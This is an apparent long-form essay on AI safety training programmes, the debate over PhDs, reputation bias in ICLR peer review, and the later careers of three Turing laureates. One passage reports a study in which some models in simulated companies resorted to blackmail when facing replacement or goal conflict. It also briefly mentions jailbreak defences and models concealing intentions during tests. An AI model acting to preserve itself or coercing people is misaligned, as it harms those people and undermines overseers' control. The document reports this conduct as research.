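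Anthropic has published several hiring rates, which cover different groups. It hired 40% of its first cohort, which began in March 2025, and 80% of that cohort published their research, according to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic AI Fellows Program* (2025). Anthropic had planned that cohort as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, so one more hire would have raised the rate by 7 to 10 percentage points. According to the May 2026 posting, 25% to 50% of fellows had received a full-time offer, depending on the cohort, though some may have declined. By autumn 2026, when more than 200 people had taken part, over 35% of fellows from past cohorts had joined Anthropic full-time, and over 65% of all fellows had published.

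### What would have happened anyway

In the 2024 survey of early MATS alumni, 78% of respondents were working on alignment. Only 46% of alumni responded, or 72 out of about 157. The share among all early alumni could therefore be anywhere from 36%, if no nonrespondents were working on alignment, to 90%, if all of them were. It was probably below 78%, because people who have done well are usually more willing to describe their careers. A 2025 survey had 123 respondents, and MATS warns that they were mostly engaged and successful alumni.

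Even if every former fellow replied, the results would not show how much the programmes helped. Someone who beats 94% of applicants, already wants to work in AI safety and has a good reference might have found a job in the field anyway. Anthropic's fellows might have too, since the company chose them partly for the skills it looks for in employees.

A fairer test would follow people who nearly got in. In summer 2026, 63 applicants impressed a mentor enough to be ranked but went on a waiting list. If those who never got a place did almost as well over the next few years as people who got one, MATS would deserve little credit for its participants' later success. The comparison would have to adjust for mentors ranking stronger candidates higher, much as Miserocchi and colleagues adjusted for referees' scores when they compared accepted and rejected authors at ICLR.

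For now, the main evidence is what alumni believe. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and says Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". An alumnus who founded Timaeus, another research group, thought a similar research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later.

In the 2025 survey, 32 alumni credited MATS with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. A place at MATS therefore provides both training and a new credential, much like a doctorate.

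Some fellows have influenced how a lab releases its models. One Anthropic fellow developed a method that needs only a handful of examples to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Anthropic says this work became a key component of the protections it applies to models that pose greater risks. The company already wanted such protections and might otherwise have assigned the work to an employee, so the fellow may have affected how soon the protections were ready or how well they worked more than whether they were built.

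### The dispute over doctorates

Adam Gleave, who co-founded the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI and has a PhD, thinks many people entering the field undervalue doctorates. His argument is about research leads, who decide which ideas to pursue and how to respond to the results. He says someone who would rather carry out other people's ideas will learn faster as an engineer on a great team.

Gleave points out that testing one idea can easily take six months. An experienced adviser can often tell in one meeting whether the idea is promising, and explain why. A student who proposes an idea every week therefore gets much more practice judging ideas than someone who works alone and waits for each result. Universities also fund students for several years, which is long enough to try more than one ambitious project.

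Gleave adds that a PhD drills researchers in basic methods, such as comparing a new technique with a simple alternative, repeating experiments with different random starting points, and reporting the uncertainty in their results. He often finds these steps missing from safety research by people who have neither done a PhD nor worked closely with an experienced researcher.

*AI safety technical research*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, also reports that the vast majority of research leads have a PhD. But many of them started their careers before programmes like MATS existed. Gleave concedes that PhD programmes may produce good researchers partly because they admit promising people.

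The case against is set out in *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, whose author left a doctoral programme in Germany. One objection is time, since a PhD takes three to seven years and AI is changing quickly. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much better a researcher becomes. Suppose that a PhD takes five years, produces nothing useful along the way, and then makes each year of work *q* times as valuable as it would otherwise have been. If safety research will matter for another *T* years, the doctorate pays off when

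*q*(*T* − 5) > *T*, or equivalently *T* > 5*q*/(*q* − 1).

If the PhD triples the value of later work, it is worth doing when *T* is more than 7.5 years. If it raises that value by only half, *T* must be more than 15 years. These thresholds would be lower for students who do useful research during their PhD. Gleave agrees that people who expect AI to transform the world within five years have little reason to start a PhD in order to become a research lead.

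Another objection is that a supervisor may have many students, meet each of them once a week and know little about their topics. Other critics of Gleave's argument say that many PhD programmes teach poor methods and reward obscure writing. He accepts that such research groups exist and advises applicants to question an adviser's current students. But he thinks most students with a flawed adviser still turn out fine, because they also learn from classmates, postdoctoral researchers and peer review.

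*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* also argues that AI safety rewards people who can show good work, whatever their degrees. For example, the leaders of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degree. These examples may reflect survivorship bias, but the fellowships' entry rules support the general point. According to the essay, a PhD is still necessary for becoming a professor and adds credibility in AI governance.

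It also notes, in favour of PhDs, that a student who takes a doctoral place and works on safety may add a researcher to the field. The university might otherwise have given the place to someone with no interest in the subject, whereas a safety organisation that turns someone down will usually hire another person who cares about safety.

Both sides agree that good mentors and practice at judging ideas matter most. They disagree mainly about where newcomers are likely to find that mentorship and practice, and how many years are left to use what they learn.

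### How quickly researchers find out they are wrong

MATS and the Anthropic programme offer the frequent advice that Gleave values, but for a much shorter time than a doctorate. A MATS fellow who met a mentor weekly would have 12 meetings, or about 64 with the longest extension, while a doctoral student who met an adviser 45 times a year would have 225 in five years. Independent researchers may get feedback only every few months. Employees of a company or non-profit usually get feedback from managers and colleagues more often than doctoral students do from their advisers, but may have little chance to test their own ideas if managers set the research agenda.

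A mentor's advice is a prediction that may be wrong, and if the mentor has poor judgement, frequent meetings will teach a fellow the same mistakes faster. Experiments can correct them both, but only on questions experiments can answer. Feedback-driven and credentialed research therefore differ in how people learn as well as in how others judge them.

| | Feedback-driven research | Credentialed research |
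|---|---|---|
| Typical question | Does this method block more jailbreaks? | Could people control a system far more capable than themselves? |
| Who can check the answer | Anyone with the model and the code | Mainly experienced researchers, who may disagree |
| Time to an answer | Days to months | Years, if ever |
| How a newcomer gets noticed | A good result | A reference, a known co-author or a prestigious venue |
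| Common mistake | Confusing the test with the real problem | Trusting a weak argument because of who made it |

Anthropic fellows' work on subliminal learning is an excellent example of feedback-driven research. The fellows had a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers also developed a preference for owls, but only if both models had started from the same base model. Other researchers can repeat the experiment.

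In another project, fellows placed 16 models in simulated companies where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. When the models faced replacement or a conflict of goals, some resorted to harmful actions, including blackmail. The experiment quickly showed that models could behave this way in a simulation, but not how often they would do so in a real company or whether a more capable model would hide its intentions during the test. A researcher with four months to produce a paper has good reason to choose a question they can answer in that time.

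Doctoral students have more time but face a similar temptation. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* criticizes academics for often asking whether a project will make a popular paper before asking whether it will make AI safer. Gleave agrees that a PhD does little to teach students which results matter for safety. So researchers can't rely on either route to show them whether their work is reducing harm.

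In August 2026, MATS opened applications for a residency of 6 to 24 months, noting that problems such as overseeing AI systems whose work people cannot review often take years of sustained effort. MATS says it will judge candidates on their work and does not require a PhD. But a panel will interview them, so their chances will still depend on whether a few experts find their ideas convincing.

AI models cannot yet replace that kind of expert judgement. When asked to predict which safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer, human experts scored 77%, while nearly all the frontier models tested up to August 2026 did no better than chance. This is a reason to be cautious about using a model to grade applicants' research skills, although assessing someone's record is a different task from choosing between proposals.

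### Mentors, referees and funders as gatekeepers

A good referee is one of the clearest advantages an applicant to MATS can have. In MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, streams ranked 19.6% of applicants with a referee from an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of those without one. For a referee in academic AI research, the figures were 11.3% and 7.1%. Some of the first gap must reflect experience, because people who have worked at a safety organisation have usually done relevant research there.

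Referee type seems less useful for predicting how well fellows do once they arrive. MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that, among 86 fellows in winter 2026, mentors gave those with a referee from a safety organisation an average rating of 7.65 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the others. Adding referee type to a prediction based on reviewers' scores did not improve it. These fellows had all passed selection, so the comparison has the same weakness as the one for coding tests.

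Employers in the field also rely on recommendations from people they know. *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, a forum post, explains that safety organisations have too few senior researchers to supervise beginners, so they look for people who need little help. The most convincing evidence that a candidate qualifies is a recommendation from a trusted colleague who has worked with them. MATS advises applicants to publish blog posts and research findings, partly to get strong references. Public work can therefore help someone without contacts, but probably only if an established researcher notices it.

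An influential mentor can also let in people whom the central process would reject. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, runs his own selection process alongside that of MATS. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that 14 of his trainees failed the central score in summer 2026, but eight of them were later ranked, mostly through his process. He may have seen abilities that the score missed, or preferred people he had trained.

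MATS also selects its mentors. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for 223 fellows in total, when MATS expected to have about 80. By choosing among the applicants, MATS helps decide which kinds of safety research get more staff. One reader objected that MATS had described its advisers on these choices without naming them, and said this made it hard for outsiders to trust the process or hold anyone accountable.

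MATS in turn depends on donors. In its report on the 2024 survey, it thanked Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and several others, and said that without their donations it could not run upcoming programmes or keep essential staff. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a large grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. MATS also lists Coefficient Giving as a possible source of funding for independent research. The same funder can therefore affect both who gets trained and who can continue doing research without a job. The report gives no amounts, so it is unclear whether MATS could survive the loss of any one donor.

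Some gatekeepers hold more than one role. The MATS board includes the director of the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, another grant-maker, and the chief executive of Redwood Research, whose researchers serve as MATS mentors. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, also awards grants through the funding platform Manifund. These links help people share information about promising researchers, but they also mean that a few people's views can influence several decisions.

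Anthropic's programme concentrates power even further, because the company pays the fellows, sets the research priorities, supplies the mentors and may offer a job at the end. A fellow who hopes for that job has a reason to avoid projects that would embarrass Anthropic, even if nobody there discourages such work.

Universities also have gatekeepers, and a doctorate is a much bigger commitment than a 12-week fellowship. MATS runs several rounds a year, encourages rejected applicants to reapply and often accepts people who have applied before. But an applicant rejected by one university can try dozens of others with separate budgets and different ideas about what is worth studying. A newcomer whose approach to AI safety appeals to none of the main mentors or funders has far fewer alternatives, and a PhD may be the easiest way to get paid to pursue it.

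## How author reputation affects peer review at ICLR

Miserocchi and colleagues found that acceptance at ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, helps young researchers get jobs at large technology companies. ICLR hides authors' names from the people who judge their papers, so an unknown author should be able to earn this credential as easily as a famous one. But many authors post their papers online under their names before ICLR has decided whether to accept them. Two studies from 2026 examined whether authors from prestigious institutions do better when their papers are posted early. Both found signs of a small advantage, which has more than one possible explanation.

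### How ICLR chooses papers

ICLR uses double-blind review, in which authors submit papers without their names and do not know who the reviewers are. Usually three or four reviewers score each paper, the authors reply to the criticisms, and the reviewers may then change their scores. For the 2026 conference, the possible scores were 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10.

An area chair, a researcher who oversees a group of papers, then decides which to accept. Most papers' scores are high or low enough to make the decision clear. For borderline papers, the area chair has to weigh the reviews, the authors' reply and the paper itself. In 2026, reviewers considered 18,906 papers. Authors withdrew 5,063 of these before a decision, and ICLR accepted 39% of the 13,726 it decided on.

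ICLR allows authors to post a preprint, a public version of a paper that has not yet passed peer review. Most AI researchers post theirs on the server arXiv, where preprints carry the authors' names. A reviewer may have read the preprint before ICLR assigned them the paper, or seen people discussing it on social media, so reviewers can learn who wrote a paper without anyone breaking a rule.

### Earlier experiments

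*Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017), which predates both ICLR studies, reports an experiment at WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining. Two reviewers of each paper could see who had written it and two could not. Those who saw the names were more likely to recommend papers by famous authors or from top universities and companies.

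In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) asked hundreds of researchers to review a paper written by the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and a little-known younger colleague. When reviewers saw only the younger author's name, 65% recommended rejection, compared with 48% when they saw no name and 23% when they saw only Smith's.

Chance also affects which papers are accepted. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS conference had two committees independently review some of its submissions. In 2021 the committees disagreed about 23% of these papers, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. When reviewers disagree this often, an author's reputation could easily influence the decision.

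### Borderline papers from 2019 to 2026

Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026) looked for this effect in ICLR's decisions in *Bias at the Borderline*. Their main data came from ICLR's public records of accepted and rejected papers and covered 31,711 submissions from 2019 to 2025. Of these, 27,142 had at least two scores and a final decision.

For each year, Ibrahim and colleagues estimated the average score at which a paper had an even chance of acceptance. They classed the 10,416 papers that scored within half a standard deviation of that point as borderline. The label is fairly loose, since the chance of acceptance rose from about 12% at the bottom of this range to 86% at the top.

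They then compared papers that had at least one author from a top-25 computer science institution with papers that had none. In 2021, ICLR accepted 55.7% of the borderline papers in the top-25 group and 45.2% of the others. In 2025 the figures were 48.3% and 44.9%. (The data for 2019 and 2020 did not include authors' institutions.)

Some of this difference could arise because the two groups received different scores or worked in different fields. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore estimated the difference between papers with equal scores, adjusting for field, length and year. They then split the papers in half and repeated the calculation on each half.

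| Borderline papers | Lower acceptance rate without a top-25 author, at equal scores |
|---|---|
| One half of the 2021–2025 data | 0.5 percentage points |
| The other half | 1.6 points |
| 2021–2025, with a preprint before the decision | 3.4 points |
| 2021–2025, with no such preprint | 0.2 points |
| ICLR 2026 | 2.8 points |

Among borderline papers, the reviewers' scores hardly differed between the two groups. The gap therefore seems to arise when the area chair decides. But the public record contains only final scores, which reviewers may have changed during the discussion, so it cannot show exactly when the groups diverged.

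The gap was also almost entirely confined to papers whose authors had posted a preprint. If area chairs were responding only to the anonymous manuscripts, the gap probably wouldn't depend so much on whether the authors' names were public.

The evidence for a gap is weaker than the table suggests. Ibrahim and colleagues shuffled the prestige labels at random among each year's papers 9,999 times. For 2021–2025, about 27% of the shuffles produced a gap at least as large as the real one, so chance could easily explain it. Only the 2026 gap was larger than chance would usually produce, with about 3% of shuffles producing one as large. They had committed to their method before collecting the 2026 data, which makes that result more convincing.

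In November 2025, during the review period for ICLR 2026, a software fault in OpenReview, the website ICLR uses to manage reviews, exposed the identities of authors and reviewers. Some reviewers and area chairs could therefore have learned authors' names even without a preprint. If they did, the 2026 gap may be larger than it would be in a normal year.

The results also depend on how one defines prestige. Authors from institutions ranked 11th to 25th had an advantage of 1.7 points over authors from outside the top 25, while those from the top 10 had an advantage of only 0.5. If area chairs simply deferred to famous institutions, the top 10 should have gained the most. The ranking also excludes company labs, so a paper written entirely at OpenAI or Google DeepMind would count as having no prestigious author.

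For an individual paper, a gap of 3.4 points matters much less than luck. It means 34 fewer acceptances among 1,000 borderline papers with preprints, whereas the two NeurIPS committees disagreed about 230 of every 1,000 papers they both considered. But a disadvantage that applies to every paper adds up over a career, while good and bad luck tend to cancel out. An author who loses early acceptances also has less to show employers, which could add to the Matthew effect.

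### Bias or better information?

Comparing acceptance rates at equal scores is a benchmark test, which cannot establish discrimination by itself because an area chair knows more about a paper than its average score. For example, the area chair might know that one reviewer found a serious flaw the others missed, or that the rebuttal answered the reviewers' criticisms very well. If papers from top institutions more often had strengths that the scores missed, a fair area chair would accept more of them at the same score.

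An outcome test instead uses what happened to the papers later. If area chairs demand more from authors outside the top 25 institutions, the papers they accept from this group should turn out better than equally scored papers from top institutions. The papers they reject from this group should also do better, because some of them would have been accepted under a fair standard.

Outcome tests can mislead too. Suppose ICLR accepts every paper with a quality of at least 6, whoever wrote it. If one group submits papers of quality 6 and 10 and another submits papers of quality 6 and 7, the first group's accepted papers average 8 and the second's average 6.5. A researcher who saw only these averages might think the first group had faced a higher bar. Looking only at borderline papers reduces this problem, because most of them are close to the bar.

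Ibrahim and colleagues counted a result as discrimination only when both tests pointed in the same direction, following a rule that the statisticians Gaebler and Goel published in 2025. They also traced about 70% of the rejected papers to later publications. They believe nobody had previously applied an outcome test to papers that a conference rejected.

They measured a paper's later success by its citations, whether it displaced earlier work in later citations, two measures of novelty, and, for rejected papers, the prestige of the venue that eventually published it. Besides institutions, they examined authors' countries and whether a team included anyone with a typically female name. For each of these three characteristics, they ran four tests on accepted papers and five on rejected ones, for a total of 27.

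None of the 27 supported a finding of discrimination. Among accepted papers with equal scores, those without a top-25 author later received slightly fewer citations than those with one, a difference of 0.07 standard deviations. Among rejected papers, the difference was 0.10 in the same direction. A higher bar for authors outside the top 25 should have produced the opposite pattern.

The results for authors' countries show why the rule requires both tests. In the main data, ICLR accepted papers from outside the rich Western democracies at least as often as other papers with equal scores. Citations alone would suggest that their authors faced a higher bar, because the accepted papers from these countries received slightly more citations than others.

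Ten of the 27 tests, including both citation tests for gender, gave no usable margin of error, so the study provides little evidence about bias against women. Citations are also a poor measure of quality when prestige itself attracts them. If accepted papers from less prestigious institutions were 0.05 standard deviations better, but a famous affiliation added 0.12 to a paper's citations, the less prestigious papers would still end up 0.07 behind. That is close to what Ibrahim and colleagues found, and it would happen even though those papers had been held to a higher standard. The researchers adjusted for authors' earlier citations to reduce this problem, but acknowledge that it could still hide a higher standard.

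### Statistical discrimination

Even if the outcome measures were perfect, area chairs could still be using authors' names. In statistical discrimination, a decision-maker judges a person partly by their group's average, because the average carries some information. For example, an area chair who recognises a preprint might think that papers from its authors' university are usually good and give this one the benefit of the doubt.

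Here is a simple version with invented numbers. An area chair estimates a paper's quality as

estimate = 0.7 × evidence from the paper + 0.3 × average quality of the group's papers

and accepts any paper with an estimate of at least 5.5. Papers from top institutions average 5.4 and other papers average 5.0. An author from a top institution then needs evidence of 5.54 to get in, while any other author needs 5.71.

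If the averages are correct, papers that barely get in have the same expected quality, 5.5, in both groups. Their later success will be about the same, so an outcome test cannot detect that the area chair used the authors' names. The test could detect an exaggerated belief. If the area chair wrongly thought that other institutions' papers averaged 4.6, those papers would need evidence of 5.89 to get in. A paper that barely cleared this bar would have a true expected quality of 5.62, so such papers should later do better than barely accepted papers from top institutions.

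This explanation fits the main results because it would produce a gap only when area chairs could tell who the authors were, and would leave no sign of a higher bar. But Ibrahim and colleagues cannot show that any area chair saw a preprint or thought about the authors' institution. The small advantage of the top 10 institutions also counts against it, unless their borderline papers were weaker in ways the scores missed.

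Double-blind review is meant to prevent this kind of judgement, accurate or not. An accurate group average may still be wrong about a particular author, who can't change it before the decision. Rejected authors outside the top 25 also published in slightly less prestigious venues than the extent of their revisions would predict. This could make it harder for them to build a reputation that would help their next paper.

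### Reputation and reviewers' scores

Reviewers, like area chairs, might recognise an author. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied whether authors' names affect reviewers' scores. The OpenReview leak had led some researchers to call for conferences to stop hiding names altogether, and Zhao and colleagues wanted to know who would gain or lose.

The study used data from ICLR 2026. It classed a paper as "open" if a preprint appeared before reviewing began on 10 October 2025, and as "blind" if no preprint appeared before the decisions in January 2026. It excluded papers whose preprints appeared between those dates. Among papers with a final decision, 5,189 were open and 6,700 were blind.

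Their model starts from the possibility that authors with strong reputations write better papers. Let π be an author's reputation and *q*(π) the rating that the work of such authors would earn on content alone. Let π̄ be the average reputation of everyone who submits. The model then predicts:

blind rating = *q*(π) + γπ̄

open rating = *q*(π) + γπ

The number γ (gamma) measures how much reviewers reward reputation when they can see it. Under blind review, reviewers treat every author as having an average reputation, so ratings rise with reputation only because more reputable authors write better papers. Under open review, ratings also rise because reviewers reward reputation itself. γ is therefore the slope of ratings against reputation under open review minus the same slope under blind review.

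Showing an author's name therefore changes the rating by γ(π − π̄). This is positive for authors with above-average reputations and negative for the rest, so well-known authors' gains from open review are matched by losses for lesser-known ones.

Zhao and colleagues measured reputation by sorting institutions into ten tiers. They placed universities by QS world ranking and asked an AI model to place companies by the strength of their research. Unlike in Ibrahim and colleagues' study, the leading company labs were in the top tier. Because a paper usually has several authors, the researchers calculated its reputation in three ways.

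| Reputation of the paper | Rise in rating per tier, blind | Rise per tier, open | Difference (γ) | Difference over nine tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First author | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.007 | 0.06 |
| Highest-ranked author | 0.057 | 0.072 | 0.015 | 0.14 |
| Average of all authors | 0.050 | 0.071 | 0.021 | 0.19 |

The last column compares the lowest tier with the highest, nine steps up. For the average of all authors, the extra advantage of an open paper is 9 × 0.021, or about 0.19 points. This is small on a scale where neighbouring scores are two points apart. If one of four reviewers gave a 6 instead of a 4, the paper's average would rise by 0.5.

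The top tier had most of its ratings advantage even without a preprint. Over nine tiers, ratings rose by 0.45 points for blind papers and 0.64 for open ones, so the rise for blind papers was about 70% as large. In the model, this part of the advantage reflects the quality of the work. The difference between blind and open papers was clearest when reputation was averaged across all authors. When only the first author's reputation was used, the difference was small enough that chance could explain it.

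A small change in rating matters most for papers near the acceptance line. Zhao and colleagues ranked papers by their best-placed author and found that each extra tier raised an open paper's chance of an average rating of at least 4.5 by 2.5 percentage points. For a rating of at least 7, the increase was only 0.3 points. Far more papers have ratings near 4.5 than near 7, so the same small boost for every paper would push more of them past 4.5 than past 7. The larger increase at 4.5 therefore doesn't mean that reviewers pay more attention to reputation when a paper is borderline.

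### What the preprint comparison cannot separate

Both ICLR studies compare papers with and without preprints, but authors choose whether to post one. Those who did came from higher-ranked universities on average (343rd in the QS rankings, compared with 427th for the rest), and they may also differ in ways that nobody measured.

Zhao and colleagues' method works only if reputation predicts quality equally well for papers with and without preprints. Suppose that researchers at top universities post early only when they have an excellent paper, while researchers elsewhere post whatever they have finished. Ratings would then rise faster with reputation among papers with preprints, even if no reviewer saw an author's name. The same behaviour could produce the pattern that Ibrahim and colleagues found, if area chairs noticed strengths that the scores didn't reflect.

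Because of this problem, Zhao and colleagues regard their estimate as an upper bound on the effect of reputation. The true effect may be larger, since some reviewers of open papers never saw the preprint. If only half of them saw it, the effect of seeing a name would be about twice the measured difference.

In an earlier study, *Estimating the causal effect of early arxiving on paper acceptance* (2023), Elazar, Zhang and colleagues examined five years of ICLR data and found that posting a preprint early had only a small effect on the chance of acceptance. The effect was about the same for authors with strong and weak reputations. Ibrahim and colleagues' results for borderline papers suggest otherwise. In a better test, authors would post preprints without their names, and a randomly selected group would reveal them before the decision.

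### AI models as reviewers

Zhao and colleagues also ran an experiment that separates reputation from quality, using AI models in place of human reviewers. They asked five models from Anthropic and OpenAI to rate each of 600 ICLR submissions several times. The paper stayed the same, but the prompt either didn't mention the author or described them as a little-known researcher, a mid-career one, or a senior figure with over 100,000 citations.

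Four of the five models (all but GPT-5.6 Sol) rated the senior figure 0.2 to 0.6 points higher than the little-known researcher. For Claude Opus 5 the difference was 0.5. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study gives two averages, 0.32 and 0.18, for what appears to be the same set-up.

The experiment shows that most of these models respond to a stated reputation, but not that human reviewers do. Telling a model that an author has over 100,000 citations is a much stronger hint than a name on a preprint, which a reviewer may not recognise. The models were also not very good judges of the papers, as their ratings had a correlation of only about 0.35 with the human ones.

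An older and much weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, also favoured prestigious universities. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave it ten published papers from different fields, attributed to invented authors at Harvard, Stanford or one of two less prestigious public universities nearby. In every field, the model scored papers lower on quality when they were attributed to the less prestigious universities. The effect on its recommendations to reject papers was smaller and less certain.

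Removing the names may not be enough to prevent this. Before the experiment, GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten papers, although it had no internet access and the final versions had appeared after its training ended. Its training data probably included preprints and press coverage of the papers. Howell and colleagues had to alter the titles and abstracts until the model no longer recognised the papers. An AI reviewer at a double-blind conference could identify a paper's authors in the same way.

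Reviewers already use AI. Howell and colleagues cite an estimate that language models had substantially modified up to 17% of the sentences in reviews at leading computer science conferences. In a trial at ICLR 2025, 27% of reviewers updated their reviews after receiving comments from an AI system. If many reviewers rely on the same few models, their reviews may share the same biases. Human reviewers' biases vary more, so a reviewer who is impressed by a famous university may be reviewing the same paper as others who are not.

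### How much peer review still matters

Many AI companies do without peer review almost entirely. A team led by John Ioannidis of Stanford, who studies how scientists do research, searched for papers from all 317 AI "unicorns" (private companies worth more than $1 billion) that existed between 1998 and 2025. As China Science Daily reported in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (2026), more than half had never published a paper or preprint with one of their researchers as first or corresponding author, the positions that usually indicate a leading role.

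The unicorns' papers made up only about 0.1% of all AI papers in 2025. OpenAI received nearly 40% of the citations in the study, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more papers that met the criteria. Google DeepMind and Meta publish many papers but are not unicorns, because Meta is publicly traded and Google DeepMind belongs to a publicly traded company.

The study did not count blog posts or technical reports, which many AI companies use to announce results. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, said that peer review can take months or years, which is too slow for most start-ups. He thinks where a company publishes matters less than whether it releases enough code, data or model weights for others to check its claims. Ioannidis finds it contradictory that companies claim to be transforming science without leaving a scientific record.

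A lab does not need ICLR's approval to train or release a model, so biased reviewing probably has little direct effect on what frontier labs build. It has more effect on who gets to work there, because labs consider publications when hiring. It also matters more to researchers outside the labs, whose papers may be their only way to get a company's attention.

Authors can avoid peer review by posting a preprint on arXiv, but first-time authors need an endorsement. In January 2026, arXiv stopped accepting a university email address as sufficient, so anyone who has never co-authored an arXiv paper in the field must now find an established author to endorse them. This is likely to be hardest for people who work alone, without a supervisor or colleagues who publish.

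In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already peer-reviewed and accepted them. Moderators had been receiving large numbers of such papers, many of them written with AI. Position papers argue for a view instead of reporting an experiment, so the rule mainly affects research that is hardest to test and for which readers already rely most on credentials.

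Posting a preprint gets newcomers' work noticed and shows that they had the idea first. But if Ibrahim and colleagues are right about the cause of the gap, it may also slightly reduce a borderline paper's chances of acceptance by revealing that no author comes from a leading institution. Letting authors keep their preprints anonymous until the decision would remove that disadvantage but would delay credit for their work.

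### Checking whether authors understand their papers

AI creates a different problem for peer review, because an author can now submit a correct and important result without understanding it. In response, the programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has limited each author to five submissions for 2027 and required a video in which an author explains the work (*STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, 2026). Authors and reviewers may both use AI. The conference received 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years.

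A video works as a signal in Spence's sense if making it takes much less effort for someone who understands the proof than for someone who doesn't. It could help an unknown researcher show that they did more than copy an AI model's answer. However, an author could memorise a script, and a video reveals things that don't show in a written paper, such as an accent or nervousness about speaking English.

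STOC also makes submissions public with the authors' names. This lets other researchers see who is submitting what, but it lets reviewers see this too, which double-blind review is meant to prevent. Proofs are easier to check than most claims in machine learning, so reputation may have less influence on whether reviewers think a result is correct. It could still affect whether they think the result is important enough to accept.

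Some academics also want universities to change how they hire. In *How Will We Judge?* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote that a group of theory faculty had urged hiring committees to consider at most three works a candidate has produced since July 2026, plus any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. This would reduce the advantage of using AI to produce many papers, and help someone with one excellent result compete against someone with twenty ordinary ones. But older researchers could still rely on everything they published before July 2026, while a new graduate might have only three papers to show.

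## Hinton, Bengio and LeCun after the Turing Award

The Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, goes to very few researchers, while ICLR accepts thousands of papers a year. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 award but have since held very different roles. Hinton left Google to warn the public about AI, Bengio stayed at a university and took on work for governments, and LeCun was a senior scientist at Meta before starting a company. They also disagree about how dangerous AI is. The award they share can't explain differences in what they have achieved, which must come from something else, such as their roles, their arguments or, in Hinton's case, a Nobel Prize in Physics.

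### The work behind the prize

ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019) reproduces the official citation, which credits the three with breakthroughs that made deep neural networks "a critical component of computing". Hinton helped develop backpropagation, which measures a network's error at the output and works backwards to adjust the connections that contributed to it. LeCun developed convolutional networks, which check every part of an image for the same features. Bengio worked on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that a network can treat related words alike.

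Most computer scientists gave up on neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book in 1969. In *Neural Net Worth*, published in Communications of the ACM, Hinton recalls that people thought he was "completely crazy" when he began graduate work in 1972. LeCun remembers a paper that Hinton wrote in coded language to get around the taboo on neural networks. The field widely accepted their approach only in 2012, when Hinton and two students won the ImageNet contest by a large margin. LeCun says that experimental results, rather than theorems, persuaded people.

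Hinton, Bengio and LeCun changed AI through feedback-driven research. The Turing Award came seven years after the result that settled the argument over their methods, so it cannot explain why other researchers adopted those methods, but it may help explain why politicians and investors later listened to the three men.

### Hinton's move from Google to public warnings

Google bought Hinton's small start-up in 2013, and by the time of the award he was a vice president and engineering fellow there (ACM, 2019). He resigned in May 2023, aged 75, and told the New York Times that he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on Google.

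Hinton gave up inside access to the company's models when he left, but he became more credible as a critic. Like the laureates Merton cited, he spoke against his own interest by warning about the technology that had made him famous. An unknown engineer who resigned with the same message would probably have received much less coverage.

In October 2024, Hinton and John Hopfield won the Nobel Prize in Physics for work that underlies machine learning with neural networks. Far more people have heard of the Nobel Prize than of the Turing Award. Hinton's warnings have clearly received attention, but it is hard to name a system, release or rule that came out differently because of them.

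Hinton has also lent his name to an annual lecture series in Toronto, which began in 2024 and has introduced younger safety researchers such as Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans to a general audience. In September 2026, he and Bengio co-wrote a paper from the think tank GovAI warning that AI could soon speed up its own development. Their co-authors included OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder.

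The paper's lead author was Alan Chan, a research fellow at GovAI. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports Chan telling journalists in Washington that models inside the labs often run without internal safeguards. Yet the caption under Chan's photograph attributes the paper to Hinton, much as Merton's Matthew effect would predict. Chan may still have gained more from the attention than he lost in credit.

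### Bengio's work for governments and LawZero

When Bengio won the award, he was a professor at the University of Montreal, ran the research institute Mila and advised Microsoft. He was already involved in policy, and in 2018 had helped write the Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI.

In November 2023, the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and asked Bengio to chair a scientific report for the participating countries. Governments and international bodies nominated an advisory panel, and independent researchers drafted the text. The first full International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. According to Foxxe Labs' *AI Safety Alliance Fractures as Companies Abandon Safety Commitments Under Competitive Pressure*, the second report involved experts from more than 30 countries, and AI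 agents are a major focus.

The report summarises evidence and does not recommend policies. A chair can affect how much space each risk gets and how the text describes disagreements, but cannot make any government act. If Bengio had declined, Britain would probably have found another eminent scientist, who might have written a noticeably different report, especially if they shared LeCun's view that many of the risks are overblown.

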